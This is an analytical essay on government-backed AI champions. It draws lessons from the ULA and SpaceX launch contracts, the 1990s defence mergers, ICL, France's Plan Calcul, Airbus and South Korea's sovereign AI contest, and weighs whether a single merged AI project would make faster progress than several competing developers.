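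Protecting ULA was expensive, but estimates of how expensive differ. At a Senate hearing in March 2014, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Air Force was paying ULA an average of $380 million a launch and that SpaceX could do the job for less than $100 million. ULA's chief executive, Michael Gass, put his company's average at $225 million. Both men had an interest in the figures they gave, and the two companies' rockets did not carry the same loads.

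The protected company, ULA, had also made the government dependent on a Russian engine, the RD-180, which powered the Atlas V rocket. Using it looked like a sensible way to save money in the 1990s. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress limited the use of Russian engines for military launches, and ULA had to develop a new rocket.

SpaceX sued again in April 2014, this time over a large rocket order that the Air Force had placed with ULA without competition. By then SpaceX had the Falcon 9, which had been carrying cargo to the International Space Station for NASA since 2012. The Air Force settled in January 2015 by agreeing to open more launches to competition. It certified the Falcon 9 that May, after a review that it said involved 150 people and cost more than $60 million.

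A month later a Falcon 9 broke up in flight with NASA cargo on board, and in September 2016 another exploded on the launch pad. ULA's supporters could fairly say that the government had been paying for reliability. But SpaceX was cheaper. In April 2016 the Air Force awarded it a contract to launch a navigation satellite for $82.7 million, about 40% less than the service had expected to pay ULA. ULA cut its prices too. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned 28 of 54 future missions to SpaceX, 19 to ULA and 7 to Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin.

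SpaceX might not have survived long enough to be certified without NASA as a customer. NASA started paying it to develop the Falcon 9 in 2006, the year the FTC cleared ULA, so NASA was funding a future competitor to a monopoly that another part of the government was protecting. In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for cargo flights.

### The defence mergers of the 1990s

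In 1993 Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry invited the heads of the large defence contractors to a dinner that the industry now calls the Last Supper. He told them that budget cuts after the Cold War would put many of them out of business and urged them to merge. The Pentagon wanted fewer suppliers, each with enough work to stay healthy. It later let companies charge it for some of the costs of merging, such as closing factories, if it expected the merger to save it money overall.

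The Pentagon reported in February 2022 that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with it on large systems, had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. Three sources supplied 90% of its missiles, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022).

The defence industry is less concentrated than the fall from 51 to 5 suggests. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) reports that the five largest contractors received 21.7% of defence contract spending in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000. That is a large increase, but more than two-thirds of the money still went to other companies in 2000. The government lost the most choice in a few products, such as missiles and combat aircraft.

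It is also unclear how much the dinner mattered. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the idea that the industry consolidated only because of it, and argues that this account puts too much blame on particular decisions. Defence budgets had been shrinking since the late 1980s, so contractors had good reason to merge even without Perry's advice.

Carril and Duggan set out to measure what the mergers did to the government as a buyer. They used records of 4.3 million contract awards and changes between 1985 and 2001, sorted into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or ground vehicles. They looked at four large deals:

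- Northrop bought Grumman in 1994.
- Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995.
- Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997.
- Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments in 1997.

Each deal affected some markets much more than others, which makes the comparison possible. Before Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged, Martin Marietta had about 21% of the weapons market and Lockheed had almost none, so the merger changed very little there. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22% and Martin Marietta 5%, so the government lost a real alternative. If mergers cause a problem, it should appear in missiles but not in weapons.

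A merger between two companies that each hold 10% of a market raises the concentration index by 200 points. Carril and Duggan estimate that such a merger increases the share of spending awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by nearly 7 percentage points from an average of 42%.

It also raises the share of spending under "cost-plus" contracts by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 15%. Under these contracts, the government pays the company's costs plus a profit, so taxpayers bear most of any overrun, whereas a company that overspends on a fixed-price contract loses money.

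The researchers found no sign that the government paid more as a result. Spending fell in the markets where the mergers had reduced competition most. The researchers also compared 118 large weapons programmes run by the merging companies with 76 run by others. After the mergers, the merging companies' programmes cost between 1% and 2% more than expected, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

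As a check, the paper also looks at the merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that the Justice Department blocked in 1998. The markets it would have affected showed no similar loss of competition, which makes it more likely that the completed mergers caused the changes in the other markets.

Carril and Duggan think the government escaped higher costs mainly because it was a powerful customer. About 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue came from the US government. A contractor that overcharged on one aircraft would risk losing the contract for the next.

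The finding about costs should be treated with some caution. The contract records do not show how many items the government bought, so lower spending could mean fewer missiles rather than cheaper ones. The study also had little information about quality, and a company with fewer rivals might save money by testing its products less. It could not rule out that large contractors had gained more influence over officials. The data end in 2001, only four years after the last merger, and some harms may take longer to appear.

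After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States needed to replace the weapons it was sending to Ukraine. *Concerns over defense industry consolidations impact on production capability* (Thropp, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official, Halimah Najieb-Locke, as saying that relying on a smaller group of contractors "impacts everybody's ability to ramp production". Mergers among contractors are probably only part of the explanation, because low orders in peacetime would have left factories with little spare capacity even in a competitive industry.

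The Pentagon had begun to change its mind long before that. It supported the Justice Department against the Lockheed–Northrop merger only five years after Perry's dinner. In February 2022, Lockheed Martin abandoned its purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the FTC sued to stop it. But the government has not undone any of the four mergers of the 1990s. Separating two aircraft makers that had combined their engineers and closed duplicate factories would be much harder than breaking up AT&T, whose local companies were already separate businesses with their own territories.

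### How far the lessons apply to AI

AI changes much faster than any of these industries did, so a mistake would probably matter sooner.

| Industry | Main customers | What helped rivals to compete | How long the protection lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone service | Households and businesses | Regulators' rulings and the break-up | 63 years, 1921 to 1984 |
| Radio | Telegraph users, then households | Patent licences and an antitrust suit | 13 years, 1919 to 1932 |
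| Satellite launch | The armed forces and intelligence agencies | NASA contracts, private money and a lawsuit | Almost 9 years, 2006 to 2015 |
| Large weapons | The armed forces | Little so far | Over 30 years, and continuing |

Even the shortest of these periods is very long in AI. Nine years ago, the paper that today's language models are based on had only just appeared. If a favoured developer turned out to be slow or careless, a correction that took as long as SpaceX's would come after several generations of models.

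Protection for an AI developer might end sooner than it did for the telephone monopoly, because its failures would be easier to see. A telephone customer in 1950 had no better network to compare with. If Chinese or open models overtook the favoured American developer, people would know within weeks. The embarrassment might push officials to end the protection, though they might instead protect the company more.

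Whether rivals can enter depends on what the protected company controls. After 1956, competitors could use Bell's patents but could not connect their telephones to its network. In AI the equivalent bottleneck would be compute. If the government made the favoured developer publish its methods, start-ups could use them in fields such as medicine or robotics, where they might need only modest computing power and could sell directly to customers. But they could not build a competing frontier model if the favoured developer had most of the country's chips.

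A new AI company would also find it harder to do what SpaceX did. SpaceX had NASA as an independent customer, and no law stopped it from building rockets while ULA had the military's business. A newcomer could still enter this way if the national AI champion had rivals, but not if there were only a single national project.

A government that was the project's main customer might be able to keep its costs down to some extent, as the Pentagon did with Lockheed Martin. But Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* describes defence as a market with only one customer, and frontier developers now sell to millions. As long as the favoured developer kept its private business, it would have less to fear from an angry official than Lockheed Martin did. The contractors in Carril and Duggan's study also still had competitors for most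 of their work, so the Pentagon could threaten to go elsewhere.

A buyer also has to know whether the product is good. The Air Force could easily see whether a rocket had put a satellite into orbit, and it could spend $60 million finding out whether to trust a new one. Officials can test how well an AI model writes software, but establishing that it is safe is much harder, because a model may pass every test and still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test. Competitors sometimes find what the tests miss, as another American company reportedly did with the weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards. A government with a single project would have to find such weaknesses itself, or rely on the project to report them.

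## What happened when other countries built national champions?

The closest industrial precedent for a national AI champion is the computer industry of the 1960s. IBM, an American company, sold more than half of the computers in much of Western Europe. Governments there feared relying on one foreign supplier for a technology that their ministries, banks and armed forces were starting to need. Britain and France each responded by merging domestic manufacturers into one company and supporting it with research money and government orders.

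### Britain and ICL

British computer makers still had roughly half of their home market in the mid-1960s, but Harold Wilson's Labour government thought there were too many of them to compete with IBM. In 1968 its technology minister, Tony Benn, backed a merger between International Computers and Tabulators and the computer business of English Electric. The new company, International Computers Limited (ICL), was the largest computer maker outside the United States. The government put in £17 million, of which £13.5 million paid for research and the rest bought about a tenth of the shares. Government departments that needed a large computer generally bought it from ICL without competitive bidding if ICL had a suitable machine.

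The £17 million was less than 1% of what IBM had recently spent on System/360, its main family of computers. It was worth about $41 million at the 1968 exchange rate, and System/360 cost about $5 billion.

The merger also left ICL with two families of computers that could not run each other's programs. Customers had bought software for one or the other, so ICL had to support both while it designed a replacement. The replacement, the 2900 series, appeared in October 1974, six years after the merger. By then, a Conservative government had advanced another £40 million to help pay for it.

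ICL made money for most of the 1970s and exported widely. Then IBM cut its prices sharply in 1979, just as a strong pound and a recession were hurting British manufacturers. In the year to September 1981 ICL lost about £50 million before tax, and reorganisation costs took the total loss above £100 million. Margaret Thatcher's government guaranteed £200 million of loans to the company in March 1981, although it disliked subsidies and had sold the state's shares in ICL in December 1979. It did so partly because so many government departments relied on ICL machines.

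ICL's new managers cut thousands of jobs and arranged for Fujitsu of Japan to supply advanced chips. The British company STC bought ICL in 1984 and sold 80% of it to Fujitsu in 1990 for about £740 million. The rescue had saved a profitable business, but not the independent British computer maker that ICL was created to be.

### France and the Plan Calcul

In 1964 the American company General Electric bought half of Bull, the leading French computer maker. The American government then held up the export of powerful computers that French scientists wanted for nuclear weapons research. Charles de Gaulle's government responded in July 1966 by adopting the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. That December several French electrical groups combined their computer subsidiaries to form a new champion, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

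CII received research subsidies worth several hundred million francs in its first five years, and officials pressed public bodies to buy its machines. One of its first large computers, the 10070, was a Californian design made under licence. By the early 1970s CII had about a tenth of the French market, while IBM still had more than half.

In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European alliance called Unidata. France abandoned the alliance two years later and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, a former General Electric business that by then belonged to Honeywell, another American company. French shareholders held 53% of the merged company and Honeywell 47%. The state promised it 1.2 billion francs in subsidies over four years and about 4 billion francs in orders. The government had put its champion into a partnership with an American manufacturer less than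 ten years after launching a programme to escape American control.

François Mitterrand's government nationalised the company in 1982 and put it at the centre of the Bull group. Bull lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990 and about 13 billion more over the next three years. In 1994 the European Commission approved a rescue in which the state supplied 11.1 billion francs of new capital, and the government then began to sell its shares. The French technology group Atos bought Bull in 2014. In July 2025 the state agreed to buy back Atos's supercomputer business, much of which came from Bull, for up to €410 million.

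The Plan Calcul also created a public research institute, now called Inria, in 1967. One of the institute's teams, led by Louis Pouzin, built an early computer network called Cyclades, whose design influenced the internet. Inria is still a leading centre for computer science, so the part of the plan that funded open research has lasted much longer than the protected company.

### Why the computer champions fell behind

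A small home market cannot be the whole explanation, because General Electric and RCA had the enormous American market at home and also failed against IBM. General Electric sold its computer business in 1970, and RCA left the business a year later and wrote off $490 million.

Japan protected its computer makers more strictly than Britain or France and did better, so protection doesn't explain the British and French results well either. Until the mid-1970s, Japan restricted imports and foreign investment. It supported several companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, which shared some research but competed for customers. In 1979 Fujitsu overtook IBM in computer sales in Japan. Japan also had a larger market than Britain, so the number of companies was not the only difference.

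IBM's scale is the better explanation. In 1980 IBM's revenue was about $26 billion, roughly sixteen times ICL's, and IBM spent about $1.5 billion on research and engineering, nearly as much as ICL's total revenue. A company of ICL's size could survive only by choosing customers or products that IBM neglected.

Digital Equipment Corporation started in Massachusetts in 1957 with $70,000 from investors and sold small, cheap computers to laboratories and factories. By 1980 its sales were larger than ICL's. The European governments had instead directed their champions to build large general-purpose computers, where IBM was strongest. That was a natural choice for officials, who wanted a domestic replacement for the machines their departments already used, but it may have been the worst choice commercially.

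An AI champion in a middle-sized country faces a similar problem today, because the leading American developers can spend far more on each new model. An American champion would not have this problem at home, because it would have the advantages IBM had.

### Airbus

Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is the strongest counterexample. French and German companies founded it in December 1970 with their governments' support, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Its first aircraft, the A300, sold so badly that Airbus went more than a year without an order in the mid-1970s. Airbus then lent four A300s to the American airline Eastern Air Lines for six months. Eastern liked them and ordered 23 in 1978. Airbus delivered 793 aircraft in 2025, compared with Boeing's 600.

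Governments supported Airbus mainly through "launch aid", which covered much of the cost of developing an aircraft. Airbus repaid the money from sales, so the governments bore the loss if the aircraft did not sell. Gellman Research Associates (1990), in a study for the US Department of Commerce, estimated that the support totalled $13.5 billion by 1989. A 1992 transatlantic agreement limited launch aid to a third of development costs.

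Airbus's commercial success doesn't show that its subsidies were worth the money to Europe, so economists have simulated the aircraft market with and without the company. In *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, Baldwin and Krugman (1988) found that airlines and their passengers gained most from the A300. The net effect on Europe was uncertain because the subsidies offset much of the benefit. In *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case*, Neven and Seabright (1995) studied a wider range of aircraft and found a gain for Europe, but most of it came from profits that Boeing and McDonnell Douglas would otherwise have made. Airlines benefited only modestly, partly because dividing orders among more manufacturers raised the cost of each aircraft.

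Irwin and Pavcnik's *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004) estimated that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the 1992 limit on subsidies. So the subsidies had probably been making aircraft cheaper for airlines everywhere, including American ones. All three studies had to make assumptions about costs that manufacturers keep secret. On this evidence, Airbus was worthwhile for Europe if one counts the profits it took from American companies, but it is much less clear that it was worthwhile for the world.

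Regardless of how governments treated it, Airbus had an advantage over ICL and CII because an aircraft design can sell for decades, which gave a late starter time to recover its costs. The A320 first flew in 1987, and updated versions are still among the best-selling aircraft in the world. Computers went out of date within a few years, and AI models do so within months.

Airbus also had to persuade foreign airlines that were free to buy from Boeing. The same French and British governments had paid for Concorde, a supersonic airliner that was technically brilliant but failed commercially. Only their own national airlines bought it. Airbus struggled to find customers at first, and its managers and governments learned from this what airlines would accept. CII's managers had guaranteed orders, so they learned much less.

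Airbus resembles a single AI project only in part. It combined European efforts but gave the world's airlines another supplier, whereas a single American AI project would reduce the number of suppliers.

### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 South Korea began a contest to find its AI champions. The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted homegrown foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies can adapt to particular uses. On 4 August 2025 it chose five teams over competitors including Kakao and KT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research led the five teams. The ministry planned to spend about 200 billion won ($136 million) on chips, data and researchers, The Korea Times (2025) reported. It would eliminate one team every six months until two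 remained.

The target was a model at least 95% as good as the world's leading models. The teams also had to train their models from scratch, because the project was meant to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology.

This second condition decided the first round in January 2026. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that, according to the ministry, Naver Cloud, which many had expected to win, had adapted existing foreign models. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to drop only one team. It then offered an extra place to bring the number of teams back to four. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) cites an unnamed industry insider who said many companies saw little to gain for the risk. Motif Technologies,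 a start-up that had lost in the original selection, took the place.

Motif had the best benchmark results in the second round but was eliminated. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several tests into an index scored out of 100. The scores in this table come from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

| Team | Joined | Index score, August 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
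|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | August 2025 | 31 | In the final round |
| SK Telecom | August 2025 | 35 | In the final round |
| Upstage | August 2025 | 37 | In the final round |
| Motif Technologies | Early 2026 | 47 | Out since August 2026 |
| Naver Cloud | August 2025 | None | Out since January 2026 |
| NC AI | August 2025 | None | Out since January 2026 |

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, while experts awarded 35 and users 25. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. The index behind the ranking counted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to a ministry briefing transcribed in 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*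 (2026). If the ministry simply scaled the index down to 25 points, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points. The best and worst teams in the user evaluation were five points apart, enough to cancel that lead.

Motif objected and asked to see the detailed scores. The ministry had looked into suspicions that a team had tuned its model to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation. So the contest had eliminated a small company with an unusually strong model. That may still have been reasonable, because LG and SK Telecom have many business customers and could put a national model to use much faster than a start-up. The result depended heavily on the scoring rules, which officials have to write before they know what the teams will build.

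For the second half of 2026, the ministry promised the three remaining teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half, and estimated the six-month rent at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. At that price, each team probably gets 1,000 chips, because if the three teams shared them, each chip would cost more than $20 an hour.

LG seems to have improved since August. In November it released an upgraded model that matched two leading Chinese open-weight models on AI agent tests that LG ran itself, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). On an office automation test, it scored 74.6, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM 5.3. The final round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to name the two winners in mid-February.

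### From a contest to a single company

By the time the teams reached the final round, the government doubted that the contest could produce what it wanted. After Anthropic unveiled its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Korean officials concluded that they were falling further behind the leading AI developers. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon admitted in August that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

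The South Korean government now plans a second programme, starting in March 2027, that would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The state would buy shares, much as the United States did with Intel, and private investors would have to match its investment. One option is to bring together the country's best AI developers in a single new company.

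Ryu said the ministry had to choose between giving competing companies more chips and pooling everything in one effort. He said the companies in the contest had told the ministry that only pooling would work at the frontier. These companies know the costs better than anyone, but they also stand to receive the money.

Ryu called it unrealistic for even the pooled effort to match the best-funded American companies and hoped it would come close to the top Chinese open models, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모*. The effort is in the position ICL was in, but with a much larger subsidy.

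The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry changed its plan because a jump from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism (김, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모와 프론티어 AI, 별개 사업 아냐"*). It now plans an open call for applicants. The two winners may apply but have no guaranteed place, and companies that never entered the contest may apply too.

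This has not satisfied the critics. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, said that a company with 16 trillion won of capital, 5 trillion of it public and 11 trillion private, could amount to favouring a particular group with a monopoly. Bae answered that the ministry had not settled the company's form or the public share (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자*). Park's total may be too high, since the company would have about 9.4 trillion won if private investors only matched the state's contribution.

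The timetable is another difficulty, because a team in the contest has to decide whether to apply before it knows if it has won. The ministry said it would open applications in December, as soon as parliament passed the budget, and choose the companies as early as February. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University also doubts that the country needs both programmes. He said in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that if the frontier model succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use it and ignore the contest's models. Bae responds that many industries want a cheaper, specialised model and don't need the largest one.

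The budget Parliament passed on 2 December gives the ministry 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry's published outline is only about two pages long, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, so it is hard to tell how much of the frontier plan was left unchanged.

South Korea also supports several companies at once in AI agents. In a programme called "AI for all", groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch free agents this month, with government computing power equal to 512 B200 chips. Their competitor Pickle, an agent from a Korean-founded start-up based in the United States, reached 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026).

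### France, Canada, Japan and China

France comes closest to choosing an AI champion without a contest. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, had the former digital minister Cédric O as an early adviser. The public investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in it, and President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers in February 2025 to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models. But Mistral has raised most of its money from private investors. The largest is ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, which invested €1.3 billion in September 2025. French customers can still buy from anyone, so Mistral is more like Airbus than CII.

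Canada made a similar choice on a smaller scale. In December 2024 the government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells AI to businesses, so it could buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre. Some of the money would go to the American company CoreWeave, which was to run the data centre. The grant was part of a C$2 billion programme that also pays for public supercomputers and helps smaller companies rent chips.

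Japan began by helping many developers. In February 2024 its economy ministry started GENIAC, a programme that pays part of the computing costs of companies and universities training their own models. It supported ten projects in the first round and 24 in the third. Japan may now be moving in the same direction as South Korea. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years for a new company to build a much larger domestic model. The reported participants include SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks.

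In 2017 China's science ministry chose Baidu to lead a national AI platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The list grew to 15 companies by 2019, and people began to call them the "national team". Being chosen brought prestige and made it easier to work with local governments, but it did not keep competitors out.

The ministry also failed to predict which companies would matter most in language models. DeepSeek, which startled American investors in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model, was funded by a hedge fund and did not exist when the ministry drew up its list. DeepSeek's low prices had already set off a price war in May 2024, in which Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%. Chinese officials can favour companies with contracts, land and credit, and they have protected Huawei's position in AI chips as American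 export controls tightened. In language models, though, the government has so far let dozens of companies compete for customers.

### Choosing early, late or not at all

A government that picks its champion in advance can give that company all its support from the first day. Suppose the government can afford 3,000 chips for eighteen months. A single company chosen at the start gets 54,000 chip-months. If the government supports three companies equally throughout, each gets 18,000. If it starts with three, drops one every six months and splits the chips equally among those left, the winner has 1,000 chips, then 1,500, then 3,000, for a total of 33,000 chip-months.

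So the contest leaves the winner with 39% less computing than it would have had as the early choice, but the government sees two rounds of results before it commits. The contest is worth that loss if officials are likely to choose badly at the start, and South Korea's experience suggests that they are. Motif did not make the original list of five but had the best benchmark score a year later. Choosing early is better if only the largest training runs produce anything useful, as the Korean ministry now seems to believe. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, September 2026) reported criticism that the contest had at first spread its chips too thinly to keep up with the frontier.

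Supporting several companies for the whole period gives each one the least computing, but the government never has to name losers. Ryu acknowledged that elimination had left a stigma on the losing companies. A private customer may reasonably hesitate to buy from a developer that its own government has rejected. In Japan's early rounds, by contrast, a company whose project ended had only used up a grant.

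A contest can also lead rivals to team up before judging begins, leaving fewer competitors. In August 2026 the South Korean government invited bids to build a cybersecurity model, and the industry expected three rival groups. *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁* (최, 2026) reports that on the day of the deadline, Naver Cloud joined LG's companies and SK Telecom recruited Upstage, leaving two bids. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still opponents in the main contest. LG's team had beaten Naver Cloud in that contest, where Naver Cloud lost its place seven months earlier.

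## Would one project make faster progress than several?

South Korean officials considered combining the country's AI developers because they thought no single Korean company could afford to reach the frontier. American developers are far richer, but they too divide their country's chips, researchers and electricity among themselves. A single project could use all of these to build one model. Whether it would finish sooner depends on how much the extra resources would speed up the work and how much less effort developers would make without competition.

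### What a merger would save

Frontier developers keep their methods secret, so they repeat much of each other's research. If one of the seven companies in the invented market spends three months learning that a training method doesn't work, the other six may each spend three months learning the same thing. In a single project, one team would run the experiment and tell everyone. The project could also move its best specialists, including people who now work for competing companies, to whatever problem was holding up the work.

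Duplicated final training runs waste less compute than they seem to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other 90% went on experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. If all seven companies worked this way, their final runs would use 10% of the country's research compute, including 2% for the leader's run. Cancelling the other six would therefore free 8%. Most of the possible saving is in the experiments, and outsiders can't tell how much these duplicate one another.

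A government could also help the project get land and electricity, but it can give several companies this help at once. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, and a new grid connection can take years. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where private companies could build AI data centres and power plants. Scarce electricity is a reason for a merger only if there are too few good sites for several companies.

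### How much speed would the extra compute buy?

Suppose the leader's share of compute rises from 20% to 50%, as OpenBrain's does in *AI 2027*. It then has 2.5 times as many chips, but its research will speed up by less than that, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and they need time to think.

If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader becomes about 1.58 times as fast and finishes 12 months' work in about 7.6 months. If speed grows only with the fourth root, it becomes 1.26 times as fast and needs about 9.5 months. If the merger also delays the work by three months, the leader still finishes 1.4 months sooner in the first case than if it had kept its 20%, but half a month later in the second.

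The square root corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 and the fourth root to 0.25. Published estimates fall on both sides of these numbers. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use 0.20 in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They base it on American research organisations, which spend about 80% of their output on pay, and attribute the remaining 20% to capital, which in their model means computing. The figure fits the long-run record quite well, since computing resources have doubled roughly every two years and AI papers and patents only every ten.

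However, AI developers spend money very differently from a typical research organisation. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs to keep costs down, the exponent for each input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute accounts for the rest, its exponent is about 0.67.

| Exponent | Basis | Time for 12 months' work | After a three-month merger delay |
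|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Pay in American research organisations | 10.0 months | 1.0 month lost |
| 0.25 | Illustration (fourth root) | 9.5 months | 0.5 months lost |
| 0.50 | Illustration (square root) | 7.6 months | 1.4 months gained |
| 0.67 | Spending on training AI models | 6.5 months | 2.5 months gained |

The merger breaks even at an exponent of about 0.31. It also looks better for longer jobs, because the delay happens only once and the extra speed continues. With the fourth root, the merged company would only just make up a three-month delay on a job that would otherwise have taken 15 months.

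An exponent of 0.67 is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures how compute adds to research effort, and doubling the effort doesn't double the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If progress grew with the square root of research effort, the exponent for compute would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, and the merger would gain the leader about five days. A merger could also reduce the duplication by letting researchers at competing companies talk to each other, but nobody has measured by how much.

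The leader's gain also depends on whether it gets its rivals' researchers or only their chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how easily AI developers can substitute compute for research labour. In its main model, the two are good substitutes. In a second model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. If the second model is right, a leader that took over its rivals' data centres might gain very little unless it also got their staff.

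Compute matters over the long run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about 45% to 50% more slowly. But a merger moves existing chips to one company once and doesn't make the country's compute grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a leader that kept its 20% share would have 2.5 times its present compute in about nine months. The merger would give it that compute nine months sooner, and a three-month delay would cancel a third of that gain.

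### How long would the merger take?

The project in the illustration could lose three months by stopping work entirely for that long or by running at three-quarters speed for a year.

In April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, partly to concentrate their computing power on one model. It announced that model, Gemini, eight months later, which is quick for a new frontier model. Google later caught up with OpenAI, so the merger may well have helped. But the two laboratories already had the same owner and used the same chips, so combining them was probably easier than combining rival companies would be.

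Separate companies would have more to combine because they train their models on different chips. Google uses chips of its own design, Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's as well as Nvidia's, and most other developers rely on Nvidia. Engineers tune their software closely to the hardware, so moving a large training run from one kind of chip to another takes a lot of work. ICL needed six years to overcome a similar mismatch between its product lines. An AI project could avoid some of this work by leaving each data centre as it was and running separate experiments there, but it would then struggle to use all its chips for one very large model.

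A project that works closely with the government would probably also be more bureaucratic, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by the research organisation Forethought. Foreigners generally cannot get an American security clearance, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. Secrecy could also cancel out the benefit of sharing findings. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what they needed for their own jobs. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow open discussion among the laboratory's scientists, because they could not solve the problems otherwise.

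### Would a company without rivals try as hard?

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist may gain less from an invention than a newcomer would. Suppose a monopolist makes $10 billion a year from its current AI model, and a better one would raise that to $12 billion. The monopolist would gain only $2 billion a year, because the other $10 billion would replace profit it already makes. A newcomer that took over the market with the better model would gain the full $12 billion. If the model cost $5 billion a year to develop, the newcomer would build it and the monopolist would not.

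Google's history with chatbots fits Arrow's theory quite well. Its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot but did not release it to the general public. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a good chatbot might have drawn people away from those results. OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a competing product within ten weeks. Its executives had said they were worried about giving people wrong answers, which is also a good reason to wait. Arrow's theory may therefore explain only part of the delay.

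Richard Gilbert and David Newbery countered Arrow in 1982 by pointing out that a monopolist facing a possible newcomer has a lot to lose, and may invest heavily to keep the newcomer out. This would give a national champion that still had rivals a strong incentive to keep improving. A single project would face no such threat at home, though it might still work hard because of competition from China, or because the government paid it for results rather than leaving it to rely on sales. Arrow's argument is therefore strongest against a protected company that sells to the public, and weaker against a government laboratory with an urgent mission.

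The best-known evidence comes from Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, who in 2005 compared levels of competition and patenting in British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by profit margins, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U. They argue that companies with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other, while a company that is far behind may give up if catching up would bring little profit.

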